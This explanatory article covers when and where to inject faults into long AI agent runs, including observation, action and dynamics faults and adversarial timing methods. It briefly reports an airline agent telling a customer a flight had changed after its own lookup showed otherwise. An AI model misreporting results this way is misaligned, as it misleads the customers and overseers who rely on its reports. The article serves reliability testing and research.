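# Choosing when and where to inject faults in long AI agent runs

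## What is fault injection in an agent's run, and why does the moment matter?

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. It has long been used in dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with machines that must keep working. Operators of large online services now use it on their live systems, under the name chaos engineering, to find weaknesses before their customers do. Developers also use it to test AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or send a message. The developer makes a tool time out or return a wrong result, then watches whether the agent still finishes the task. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that conventional software has no awareness to measure, but an agent writes down how it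 interprets the situation, so a tester can check whether it noticed the fault as well as whether it recovered.

*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which every tool call passes through a layer between the agent and its tools. The layer records the call and, when a fault is due, changes the response before it reaches the agent. Some test suites also grade the severity of faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), for example, applies chaos engineering to agents, with a scale of fault levels for infrastructure failures. The property these tests measure is usually called robustness, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions worsen.

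### A refund in forty steps

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that two items in an order arrived broken, and asks for a refund for one and a replacement for the other. A customer-service agent handles the request in forty steps, each a tool call.

| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Identifies the customer and reads the order |
| 7–14 | Reads the refund policy and the shipping record |
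| 15–22 | Looks up prices, discounts and stock, and works out a refund of $84 |
| 23 | Issues the refund |
| 24–33 | Creates the replacement order and books the delivery |
| 34–38 | Reads both records back to check them |
| 39–40 | Writes to the customer and closes the case |

A step consists of an action and an observation, which is whatever the tool sends back. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, write a run, or trajectory, as a sequence of triples (Sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). Here aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the observation that follows, and Sₜ is the state, which consists of the task, the current plan, the earlier results and anything else needed to continue. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has seen so far, and in a language-model agent it is in effect the model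 itself. The reward is a number that scores the run, such as 1 if the right refund and the right replacement exist at the end and 0 if they do not. A rollout is one sampled run, and because models choose actions partly at random, ten rollouts of the same refund can take ten different paths. A developer can also start a rollout in the middle, for instance from the state after step 22, and the steps before that point are then its prefix.

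Forty steps is an ordinary length for an agent run. Tasks in *Interlock* (2026) take a median of 40 tool calls, compared with 12 in ClawGym, its comparison task set. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), runs average 28 steps on software repair tasks in SWE-bench and 33 on command-line tasks in TerminalBench. Desktop computer tasks take longer, with a median of 76 tool calls and a range of 14 to 471 in *WeaveBench* (2026), and a median of 121 steps in *AgentHorizon* (2026). In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a user keeps sending corrections, one of the longest coding sessions took over 1,000 steps.

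Measured in human working time, the tasks have grown fast. The evaluator METR tracks this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A time horizon can't be converted into a number of steps. METR warns that it measures task difficulty, and that agents usually take fewer actions than people do. The step count also depends on how the run goes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points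 out that a task that needs twenty operations can take eighty if the agent keeps failing and trying again.

### From fault to failure

Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from dependable computing that people mix up in everyday speech. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to.

Suppose a fault makes the price lookup at step 16 of the refund return $48 when the true price is $84. The agent uses $48 in its calculation, which puts an error in its own state. When it pays out $48 at step 23, the error spreads to the shop's accounts. The failure comes at step 40, when the agent closes the case with the customer $36 short. The agent can interrupt this sequence at any stage before the case closes. If it compares the price with the invoice at step 19, it only has to correct a number, but if it catches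 the mistake at step 36, it has to make a second payment because the first has already gone out.

The wrong price is a quiet fault because the result is well formed and nothing in it signals trouble. A timeout is a loud fault, since the tool returns an explicit error message. The meaning of a test result depends on what the agent had already seen, especially with quiet faults. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent whose request to change a booking is silently dropped by the test layer, while the tool still reports success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then looks up the booking and finds it unchanged. In another, it looks up the booking first and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. The fault and the false statement are the same in both runs, but only the second agent ignored evidence it already had.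 There were 44 runs in which an agent relied on an injected falsehood and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of those runs and after it in 27.

Errors that nobody injects can also start long before their symptoms appear. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It placed the origin of the failure at a median of 18% of the way through the run, with the symptom appearing a median of 67% of the run later. In a forty-step run, that would mean an error at about step 7 and a delay of about 27 steps. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the labels are a model's judgement, but a long delay between cause and symptom is consistent with the refund example.

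### What the moment means for training

Developers also inject faults while they train an agent, so that it learns to recover. Many use group-relative training, a family of reinforcement-learning methods whose best-known member is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the trainer scores each rollout against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group mean replaces a separate model that would otherwise estimate how well the agent should have done.

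Suppose the agent attempts the refund eight times and succeeds six times. Then m is 0.75 and s is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure one of −1.73. If the faults are so severe that all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The same happens when all eight succeed. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on unreliable tools and found that, without partial credit for unfinished tasks, 38% of their training tasks had no variation in reward.

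The timing of a fault also affects this calculation. In its basic form, the method gives one advantage to the whole rollout. If an agent handles the first 37 steps of a 40-step rollout well and then mishandles a fault at step 38, the method marks down all 40 steps, including the 37 good ones. If faults fall at different steps in different rollouts, the group comparison also mixes skill with luck. An agent that meets a fault at step 3 has 37 steps left to repair the damage, while one that meets a fault at step 39 has only one. The formula attributes the difference in their rewards to how well they acted.

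### Kinds of injection schedule

An injection schedule is the rule that decides at which steps faults fire. The simplest kind names a fixed step. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) always corrupts the first tool call, replacing one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. This makes runs easy to compare, but the results only apply to faults that occur before the agent has done any work. A schedule can also set the position relative to the length of the task, although Kraishan's rule, which aimed for the midpoint, fired at a median of step 3 in practice.

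A second kind gives every call the same chance of a fault. It needs no knowledge of the task and is easy to add to any set of tools, but its arithmetic causes problems that are easy to miss, as explained below.

Other schedules trigger the fault on the first call to a named tool. If the target is the refund tool, the fault may strike at step 23 in one rollout and step 31 in another, but both times it strikes when money moves. The drawback is that the agent may never call the tool. In Kraishan's experiments, the two faults tied to a particular tool fired in 71% and 74% of trials, while the two that could strike any call fired in 97% and 99%. Kraishan and colleagues narrow the trigger further by dropping a booking change only when the request has the right reservation, flight changes, cabin and payment method.

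A state-conditioned fault fires because of what the agent or its environment is doing. For the refund, the rule might be "when the payment has gone out and no replacement order exists yet", or "while the agent is retrying a failed call". The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) comes close to this, with rules that can match the phase of the work, the acting agent or the message channel. A tester can, for example, delay the planner's model call only during the planning phase. But a phase is a coarse description of a state, since an agent about to issue a refund may be in the same phase as one that has just issued it.

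### Why a constant chance per call is not neutral about time

Giving every call the same chance of a fault, p, treats the calls equally, but it makes the first fault more likely to come early in the run than late. The chance that the first fault has arrived by call k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises most steeply at the start.

| Chance per call | First fault within 3 calls | Median call of first fault | At least one fault in 12 calls | At least one fault in 40 calls | Average call of fifth fault |
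|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 14 | 46% | 87% | 100 |
| 10% | 27% | 7 | 72% | 99% | 50 |
| 20% | 49% | 4 | 93% | over 99% | 25 |
| 40% | 78% | 2 | over 99% | over 99% | 12.5 |

The bottom row matches the default in Chen and colleagues' training, which also caps the faults in one run at five. The run reaches that cap after about 12 calls, or slightly later because they allow at most two faults in a row on the same tool. In the refund run, the agent would typically meet its last fault while still reading the policy and the shipping record. There is about a 5% chance that any of the five faults remains for the second half of the run. The payment is therefore usually free of faults, and the replacement order and the final checks almost always are. An agent trained this way gets a lot of practice at recovering near the start of a task but very little near the end.

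Lifting the cap does not solve the problem, because by the time a late fault arrives, the agent has already been through a dozen others. At 40% per call, the chance of reaching call 35 without an earlier fault is about 3 in 100 million, so a long, clean run with one late fault, which is probably how many real outages look, almost never occurs. At 5% per call, about 17% of runs get that far without a fault, but 13% of forty-call runs and more than half of twelve-call runs are wasted because they have no faults at all.

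Longer tasks also receive more faults. Suresh Babu and Agrawal say this of their benchmark of 100 synthetic tasks, which applies a fault intensity λ between 0.0 and 0.5 to each eligible tool step. At λ = 0.3, a task with two eligible steps has a 51% chance of at least one fault, and a task with eight has a 94% chance. They derive each random draw from a seed that includes the task, the step and the recovery attempt, and they use the same set of trial seeds for every recovery method they compare. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a long task can still do worse than a short one at the same λ merely because it had more faults. A tester could instead fix the number of faults per run and spread them evenly, but would need to know the run's length in advance, which depends on what the agent does during the run.

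Robustness scores are hard to compare for the same reason. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows most models scoring near the maximum on fault robustness. Chen and colleagues tested 70 pairings of a model with a set of tasks, and faults lowered performance in 69 of them, by up to 46.7 percentage points. They used open-weight models, some of them small, which may explain part of the gap. But they also describe their default fault rate as a deliberately severe stress test, and scores from such a test are of little use for predicting how an agent will handle a single fault in an afternoon.

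When a run can include only a limited number of faults, someone has to choose the step, tool and situation for each one. Someone testing an agent wants moments that expose weaknesses a randomly placed fault would miss. Someone training an agent needs moments from which it can recover but doesn't always, because rollouts that all end the same way provide no training signal. A high constant fault rate produces few late faults. Faults that trigger others, or that strike while the agent is still dealing with an earlier one, seem harder to handle than a timeout on the first call, but the agent may still learn less from them. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents learn more from late, cascading or recovery-time faults than from early ones.

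## Which part of the interaction can a fault corrupt?

At a single step, a fault can change what the agent sees (the observation channel), what it does (the action channel), or the world it is working in (the dynamics channel). Reinforcement-learning researchers described all three mathematically before tool-calling language models were common, mostly for simulated robots and video games.

Their models all modify the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. The environment is in a state s, and the agent picks an action a with probability π(a | s), where π is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and returns a reward r. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

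### Changing what the agent sees

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial MDP for the observation channel. An adversary ν swaps the true state s for a false reading ν(s) on its way to the agent:

a ~ π(· | ν(s)) and s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

The agent acts on the false reading, but the environment continues from its true state. In the paper's example, a car with a GPS error plans its route from the wrong place and drives into a wall. The adversary can only choose readings from an allowed set B(s), such as all values within a sensor's margin of error. For a tool-using agent, the equivalent is a falsified tool result, such as the $48 price in the refund example. For prices, B(s) might reasonably contain last month's prices, which are wrong but believable.

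Zhang and colleagues proved that even the strongest adversary can't reduce the agent's reward by more than a constant times the largest gap between how the agent acts on a true reading and how it acts on an allowed false one. A false reading that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged therefore does no harm. They also built a three-state example in which the best policy for normal conditions gets no reward once the adversary mixes up the readings, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

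### Changing what the agent does

In the action channel, the agent sees the true state and chooses an action, but the environment carries out a different one. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions. In the probabilistic version, an adversary with its own policy π̄ takes over with probability α:

executed action ~ (1 − α) π(· | s) + α π̄(· | s)

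In the noisy version, the adversary always adds its own action ā to the agent's action a:

executed action = (1 − α) a + α ā

For a robot, a takeover is like a sudden shove, and constant noise is like carrying extra weight. Tool calls fit the takeover, or probabilistic, version better because a call can't be a mix of 90% refund and 10% cancellation. For an agent, a takeover means that software drops a call, rewrites it or sends it to the wrong tool.

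Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against both adversaries, with α at 0.1. In most tasks, the resulting policies were more robust and also did better when nothing interfered. Balancing a pole was an exception, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the task. They also tested whether the adversary has to interfere during training or only be included in the objective. With takeovers, the agent improved fully only if it experienced them, whereas with noise the objective alone brought most of the gain. This gives some support for injecting real faults during training, though it comes from simulated robots. The chance α is the same at every step in these experiments, but Tessler and colleagues mention that it could depend on the state, which would make the takeover a state-conditioned fault. An adversary with a fault budget must also choose when to use its faults, which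 the next section covers.

### Changing the world

The robust MDP, a model from 2005, covers the dynamics channel. The agent sees the true state and the environment receives the action it chose, but the rules for what happens next are uncertain. The agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst transition rule P in a set 𝒫 of possible ones:

max over π, min over P in 𝒫, of the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ

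For a tool-using agent, this channel includes a file that another program overwrites or an order that a colleague cancels while the agent is working on it.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a training method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two policies in one simulator. The protagonist tried to do a task such as walking, while the adversary pushed at fixed points on the robot's body. At each step, the protagonist received the reward r and the adversary received −r. The policies took turns learning, each against a frozen version of the other. The pushes stood in for differences between the simulator and the real world, because extra friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion.

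In tests without an adversary, the best two-legged walker that Pinto and colleagues had trained against one scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for standard training, but their best hopping and swimming robots scored slightly lower than the standard ones. The larger benefit was that policies trained against the adversary coped much better with a body mass or friction they had not met in training. The adversary also learned to vary its attack with the situation, pushing the hopping robot sideways in mid-air and working against gravity to reduce its grip when its foot was on the ground. Pinto and colleagues warned that very strong forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) later applied alternating training to the observation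 channel.

The action and dynamics channels are closely related mathematically. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats a changed action as another way of changing the transition rule, because either one alters which state comes next. But the difference matters a lot for an agent that has to repair the damage.

### One refund through all three channels

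Take step 23 of the refund example, where the agent tells the payment tool to refund $84.

| Channel | What happens | What the agent sees | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The shop pays $84, but the receipt gets lost and the tool reports a timeout | A timeout | Read the payment record and leave it alone |
| Action, dropped call | The call never reaches the payment service, and the tool reports a timeout | A timeout | Read the payment record, then send the refund again |
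| Action, rewritten call | The payment service receives $48 instead of $84 and pays it | A truthful receipt for $48 | Pay the missing $36 |
| Dynamics | The shop pays $84, but another employee reverses the payment at step 30 | A truthful receipt for $84, and nothing more until it reads the record again | Find out why the payment was reversed before paying again |

The agent can't tell a lost receipt from a dropped call. Blindly retrying is right if the call was dropped, but it pays the customer twice if only the receipt was lost. To measure this problem, Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, took actions that models had proposed earlier, such as updating a support ticket, and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's calls, interrupting it at chosen points. In 200 cases where the software crashed or received the same request again, three simple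 versions each repeated the action 117 times. A fuller version, which never repeated an action, gave each one a fixed identifier so that the target system could recognise and ignore repeats (idempotency).

Besides avoiding duplicates, an agent recovering from a crash needs to find out whether its last action took effect. Xu also tested a version that kept the identifiers but did not check the target system after a crash. It repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. An identifier would keep the shop from paying twice, but the agent would still need the payment record to know what to write to the customer. The version with full protection handled about one-seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest version. Xu tested the software around the model, so the experiment does not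 show how often a model would check on its own.

A real fault can also corrupt more than one channel. In the case He and colleagues tested, a booking change is dropped but the tool still reports success, which corrupts both the action and the observation. This is harder for the agent than a dropped call that times out, because nothing prompts it to check whether the change was made.

### Why the channel limits the useful moments

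A false reading affects the run only once the agent uses it. Schott and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that an agent acts only on its latest observation, so an observation fault at step t matters only if it changes the agent's decision at step t. But a language-model agent keeps earlier results in its context, so a false price from step 16 can have no effect until it spoils the calculation at step 22. For observation faults, a tester should therefore record both when the agent received the false value and when it first used it. If the same false price arrives during the final checks instead, it could lead the agent to change a refund that was already right.

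Action faults do most of their damage on calls that change something. If a call that only reads data is lost, the agent is missing information but the shop's records are unharmed. In the refund run, steps 1–22 and 34–38 only read, so a lost or altered call can put an error in the shop's records or in the message to the customer at no more than 13 of the 40 steps. The error then lasts until someone checks. If the refund is lost at step 23 and the call falsely reports success, the error could stay hidden until the agent reads the records back at steps 34–38. Those checks can't catch a customer message lost at step 39, because they happen before it is sent.

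An injection schedule that favours early faults is therefore worse than it first appears. With the settings of Chen and colleagues, a 40% chance of a fault per call and a maximum of five faults, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the five is left when the agent reaches the refund. The agent would practise on missing and false readings, but almost never on a lost payment. This neglect of the action channel is an unintended effect of the schedule, and it arises because this task begins with reading and ends with writing.

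Schott and colleagues note that a change to the world at even a single step affects the whole future of the run. Its effect also depends on whether it happens before or after the agent reads the relevant information. If the last replacement item sells out before the agent looks up the stock, the agent reads the correct number and has a different task. If it sells out between the lookup and the replacement order, the agent acts on information that was true when it read it. The useful time to inject a dynamics fault is therefore after the agent last checks something and before it relies on what it read.

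### How to place a fault at a chosen tool

Most injection tools for agents work through an interceptor, a layer between the agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents one called MCP-Injector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP-Injector reads the name and arguments of each call, so a tester can aim a fault at one tool, and it logs every fault it injects. It requires no changes to the agent or the tools. A permanent fault affects every matching call after it starts, a transient fault affects a single call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes.

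An interceptor can act before a call reaches the tool or after the tool has responded. MCP-Injector can return an error without contacting the real tool, and it produces wrong values by altering a real response. The timing of an error matters for calls that change something, such as issuing a refund. If the interceptor returns an error instead of forwarding the call, no money has moved and the agent should try again. But if it forwards the call and then replaces the receipt with the same error message, an agent that tries again will issue the refund twice. An agent trained only on errors returned before the tool runs could learn that retrying a payment is always safe.

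A tester usually targets a call by naming the tool and a call number, such as the second call to the stock lookup. *AgentCheck* records a run without faults, then repeats it with the recorded responses, changing only the chosen one. Any call that was not in the recording goes to the real tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, intercept model calls, safety checks and messages between agents as well as tool calls. One of their faults redirects a call to the wrong tool, and they make sure that this tool behaves differently from the intended one, since otherwise the fault would change nothing.

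They also compare each faulty run with a clean run of the same task to confirm that the fault had a measurable effect. When they delayed tool responses by about 15 seconds, the affected calls took a median of 15 seconds longer. When they delayed messages between agents by the same amount, the difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's own working time varied so much. So a log entry showing that a fault fired is weak evidence that it made any difference.

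### Results on the observation channel

Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models in three agent frameworks. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a greater share of its score than the smaller one. They based the mix of faults on bug reports from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools, and 91% of that mix was permanent. The experiment therefore mainly measures how agents manage when a tool stays broken, rather than when they get one bad response at an awkward moment. They call the mix a stress profile because people are more likely to report bugs that persist.

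Within this channel, the right repair also depends on the fault. On the weakest of five agents in *AgentCheck*, automatic retries raised success on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. On outdated data, success stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whichever fix the developers tried. Outdated data doesn't prompt a retry because, unlike a timeout, it gives no obvious sign of a fault. A later section covers how often agents notice each kind of fault.

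### Results on the action channel

AgentChaos, a toolkit that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, injects faults at the interface to the model. An agent program sends the conversation to a model over the internet, and the model replies with text or a tool call. AgentChaos alters that reply before it reaches the program, so the program acts on something the model did not write. This is mainly an action fault, but it can also become an observation fault, since the altered reply may go back to the model as part of the conversation. The toolkit's 65 fault configurations include server errors, empty replies, garbled text and replies cut to 30% of their length. A fault can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls.

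With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the faults lowered MapCoder's success rate by an average of 49 percentage points, and those of three other multi-agent systems by 18 to 24 points. A single early fault cut MapCoder's success by up to 84%, according to the AgentChaos package page. MapCoder passes work down a fixed line of planner, coder and debugger, so later stages have little chance to check what they receive, which would explain why an early fault does so much damage. Mini-SE, a single agent that works in a loop with tools, lost only 0.87 points on a different and harder set of software tasks, although a system's success rate can't fall far if it solves few tasks to begin with.

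In the developers' results, MapCoder is the most fragile system with all four models tested, but the debate system MAD is the second most fragile with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least fragile with GPT-5.2. These results only partly support the developers' conclusion that a system's design determines its robustness and that systems rank in the same order with every model.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, injected faults into the model and left the tools and environment working normally. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one of the model's billions of weights, chosen at random, as a memory error might. Across 6,814 runs, including more than 2,400 without faults, they checked the output for malformed tool calls and "token storms", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. They measured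 recovery on AgentDojo, the only one of their three test sets where an agent has several turns and can fix an earlier mistake.

| Model | Malformed tool calls | Recovered | Token storms | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some noticed that the change they wanted had not happened and sent a corrected call, while others compared their call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch. The first method involves checking the target's state, which is also necessary for handling a lost refund.

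Rubey and colleagues describe the rate of malformed calls as a share of faulty runs in one place and as a share of all tool calls in another. The 61.4% for Qwen3.8 is surprisingly high for one damaged weight, and some of those calls might have been malformed anyway, since the comparison covers only faulty runs. No run recovered from a token storm, partly because AgentDojo ends the run when a turn contains no valid action. The damage also lasts for the whole run, so the model that has to make the repair is itself faulty. An undamaged agent whose call is garbled on the way to a tool might recover more often.

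The paper also attributes higher running costs to recovery, but token storms produced 96% of the extra output, and no agent recovered from one. A few faults left the model writing fluently and making valid calls, but with a wrong number or an update that nobody had asked for. A tool would accept such a call, so no error message would prompt a repair.

### The gap in the dynamics channel

There is much less evidence on the dynamics channel, and the design of the tools is a likely reason. Schott and colleagues observe that altering an observation or an action only requires changing what passes between the agent and its environment, whereas a dynamics fault requires access to the environment itself. None of the faults listed for MCP-Injector, AgentCheck and AgentChaos changes a stored record between two calls.

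A tester could add such a fault to an interceptor by having it write to the database when a chosen call arrives, for example by cancelling the order just before the agent books the delivery. Changing the database is safer than falsifying responses, because every later read then agrees with the change. Falsified responses would have to be kept consistent across every tool that reads the order, and an agent that found a contradiction would be detecting a flaw in the test.

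## How does an adversary with few faults decide when to use them?

An adversary is any procedure that picks faults to lower an agent's success, and its fault budget is the largest number of faults it may use in one run. Timing hardly matters when the budget is unlimited, because the adversary can interfere at every step. An adversary with only one fault has to decide at each step whether to use it or save it for a better moment that may never come. Researchers first studied this problem with agents that play video games. They mainly wanted attacks that were hard to detect, but a tester can use the same methods to find where a single ordinary fault would do the most harm.

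### Striking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the timing problem as an optimization. A run has L steps. At each step t, the variable bₜ is 1 if the adversary changes what the agent sees and 0 if it doesn't, and δₜ is the change itself. The adversary looks for the values of bₜ and δₜ that

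minimise R(s̄₁, …, s̄_L), where s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ and b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

Here R is the agent's expected reward over the whole run, s̄ₜ is what the agent sees at step t, and Γ is the fault budget, which is much smaller than L.

This problem is very hard to solve exactly. It mixes yes-or-no choices with continuous ones, and every observation depends on the ones before it, so the adversary can't score each step separately and pick the best. A forty-step run has about a trillion possible patterns of strikes. A budget of three strikes reduces that to 10,701, but the adversary would still have to run the agent to measure the damage each one does.

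Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb, which they named the strategically timed attack. It measures how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(sₜ) = max over a of π(a | sₜ) − min over a of π(a | sₜ)

The adversary attacks whenever c(sₜ), which measures how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others, is at least a threshold β. If the agent finds all actions about equally good, a wrong one probably does little harm, whereas a strong preference suggests that the choice matters. The adversary then alters the image just enough to make the agent take the action it prefers least. This is an observation fault, but its effect is close to that of an action fault.

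Their example is Pong, in which the agent moves a paddle to return a ball. At step 25 the ball is far away, the preference gap is small, and changing the image has no effect on the score. At step 84 the ball is about to arrive and the agent strongly prefers to move up. Changing the image at this step makes it move down and miss the ball.

Across five Atari games, the rule cut the agents' reward as much as attacking every step did, while striking at only 25% of steps on average. At that rate, the adversary would still need ten faults in the refund run. Raising the threshold β reduces the number of strikes but doesn't cap it, so the adversary learns the total only when the run ends.

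### Striking when there is much to lose

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used a different signal, the value function that many game-playing agents have to estimate how much reward is still to come from the current state. They attacked a Pong agent only when this estimate was above 1.4, reasoning that an agent close to a reward has the most to lose. This changed about 120 frames per game. Changing every tenth frame regardless of the estimate altered about 125 frames but did much less damage, so the difference came almost entirely from timing.

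Both signals can still mislead an adversary. At step 1 of the refund run, the agent is almost certain to look up the customer, so its preference is very strong, but a timeout there would only make it retry once. The value estimate would probably peak at step 40, when the refund and the replacement both exist and a fault can hardly change the result. The adversary needs to know how much worse the run will go if it injects a fault at the current step.

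### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to estimate that directly. In their critical point attack, the adversary first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step of a run, it uses the model to simulate the next few steps without interference, and then again for each possible attack. A function T measures how dangerous a state is for the agent. The adversary strikes if the attack would change T by more than a threshold Δ:

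|T(state after the attack) − T(state without it)| > Δ

In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, T is the car's distance from the centre of the track. The adversary compares 200 steering angles at each step and looks three steps ahead, because a wrong turn usually takes a moment to have an effect. Its predictions of whether an attack would cause a crash were right 81.5% of the time.

If Δ is too low, the adversary wastes its attack at a moment when it does little harm, and if Δ is too high, the adversary may never find a moment that qualifies. Someone also has to write T by hand for each task. Sun and colleagues tried using the predicted reward as T, but the predictions became inaccurate further into the future.

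Sun and colleagues built a second adversary, the antagonist, which needs no knowledge of the task. It is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. At each step it outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a wrong action. If the number is above 0.5 and the budget isn't used up, the antagonist makes the agent take that action. Sun and colleagues compared both of their methods with Lin and colleagues' rule by counting how many steps each had to attack to make the agent fail.

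| Task | Preference gap | Critical point attack | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |
| Hopper (robot) | – | – | 1 |
| Inverted pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Walker (robot) | – | – | 3 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | – | – | 5 |

The antagonist's Atari counts cover one life in the game, so they are not comparable with Kos and Song's 120 frames for a whole game of Pong.

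An agent's strong preference for one action is a poor guide to when to attack, as the car example shows. Lin and colleagues' rule often attacked on a straight road, where the agent strongly preferred to keep going because it was earning reward quickly, but where one wrong turn of the wheel did little harm. The critical point attack came at the corner, where the car was already unstable.

The antagonist receives the state of the game but not the number of attacks it has left, so it can't be more selective with its last attack than with its first. This is a weakness because a good decision about the last attack depends on where else the antagonist could use it. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar design, in which a learned yes-or-no policy picks a limited number of states where the adversary replaces the agent's action.

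### The value of keeping a fault

The way to account for this is to treat the remaining budget as part of the state. Let Vₜ(s, b) be the reward that the agent can expect from step t onwards, in state s, if the adversary has b faults left and uses them as well as possible. At each step the adversary takes whichever option leaves the agent with less:

Vₜ(s, b) = the smaller of E₀[r + Vₜ₊₁(s′, b)] and min over f of E_f[r + Vₜ₊₁(s′, b − 1)]

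E₀ is the average over what could happen next without a fault, and E_f is the same average with fault f. The adversary still has b faults at the next step if it waits, and b − 1 if it strikes. With no faults left, it can only wait. V is zero after the last step, so the adversary can calculate the values backwards from there, a method called backward induction.

Rearranging the comparison gives the general rule. The adversary should strike when

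damage now > value of keeping the fault

where

damage now = E₀[r + Vₜ₊₁(s′, b − 1)] − E_f[r + Vₜ₊₁(s′, b − 1)]

value of keeping the fault = E₀[Vₜ₊₁(s′, b − 1)] − E₀[Vₜ₊₁(s′, b)]

A fault's damage includes everything that later goes wrong because of it. The value of keeping the fault is the extra harm the adversary can expect to do with it from the next step on. The thresholds β and Δ stand in for that value with fixed numbers, but the true value changes with the state, the steps remaining and the number of faults left.

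The recursion comes from a more general result in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012). In that paper, the agent chooses its actions knowing that only a limited number of things can still go wrong, making the problem a game against an adversary called Nature. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same game as a stack of copies of the environment, one for each possible remaining fault budget. Each fault moves the game to a lower copy, and no more faults can occur in the lowest one.

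Mannor and colleagues also compared an adversary that reacts to the run with one that must fix its choices in advance. Suppose an action can lead to either of two states and the adversary can corrupt only one. A reacting adversary can wait to see which state comes up, but one with a fixed plan has to guess. Backward induction solves the problem of planning against a reacting adversary in time proportional to the budget, whereas planning against fixed choices is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Faults that depend on the state are therefore more harmful than preset ones and, in this model, easier to plan.

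Their game assumes that the agent learns after each step whether something went wrong. That is realistic for a timeout, but not for a false price. An agent that doesn't know a quiet fault has occurred can't work out how many faults the adversary has left, so the agent's side of their solution doesn't apply to quiet faults. The adversary's side still applies if the agent's policy is fixed, as it is in most tests.

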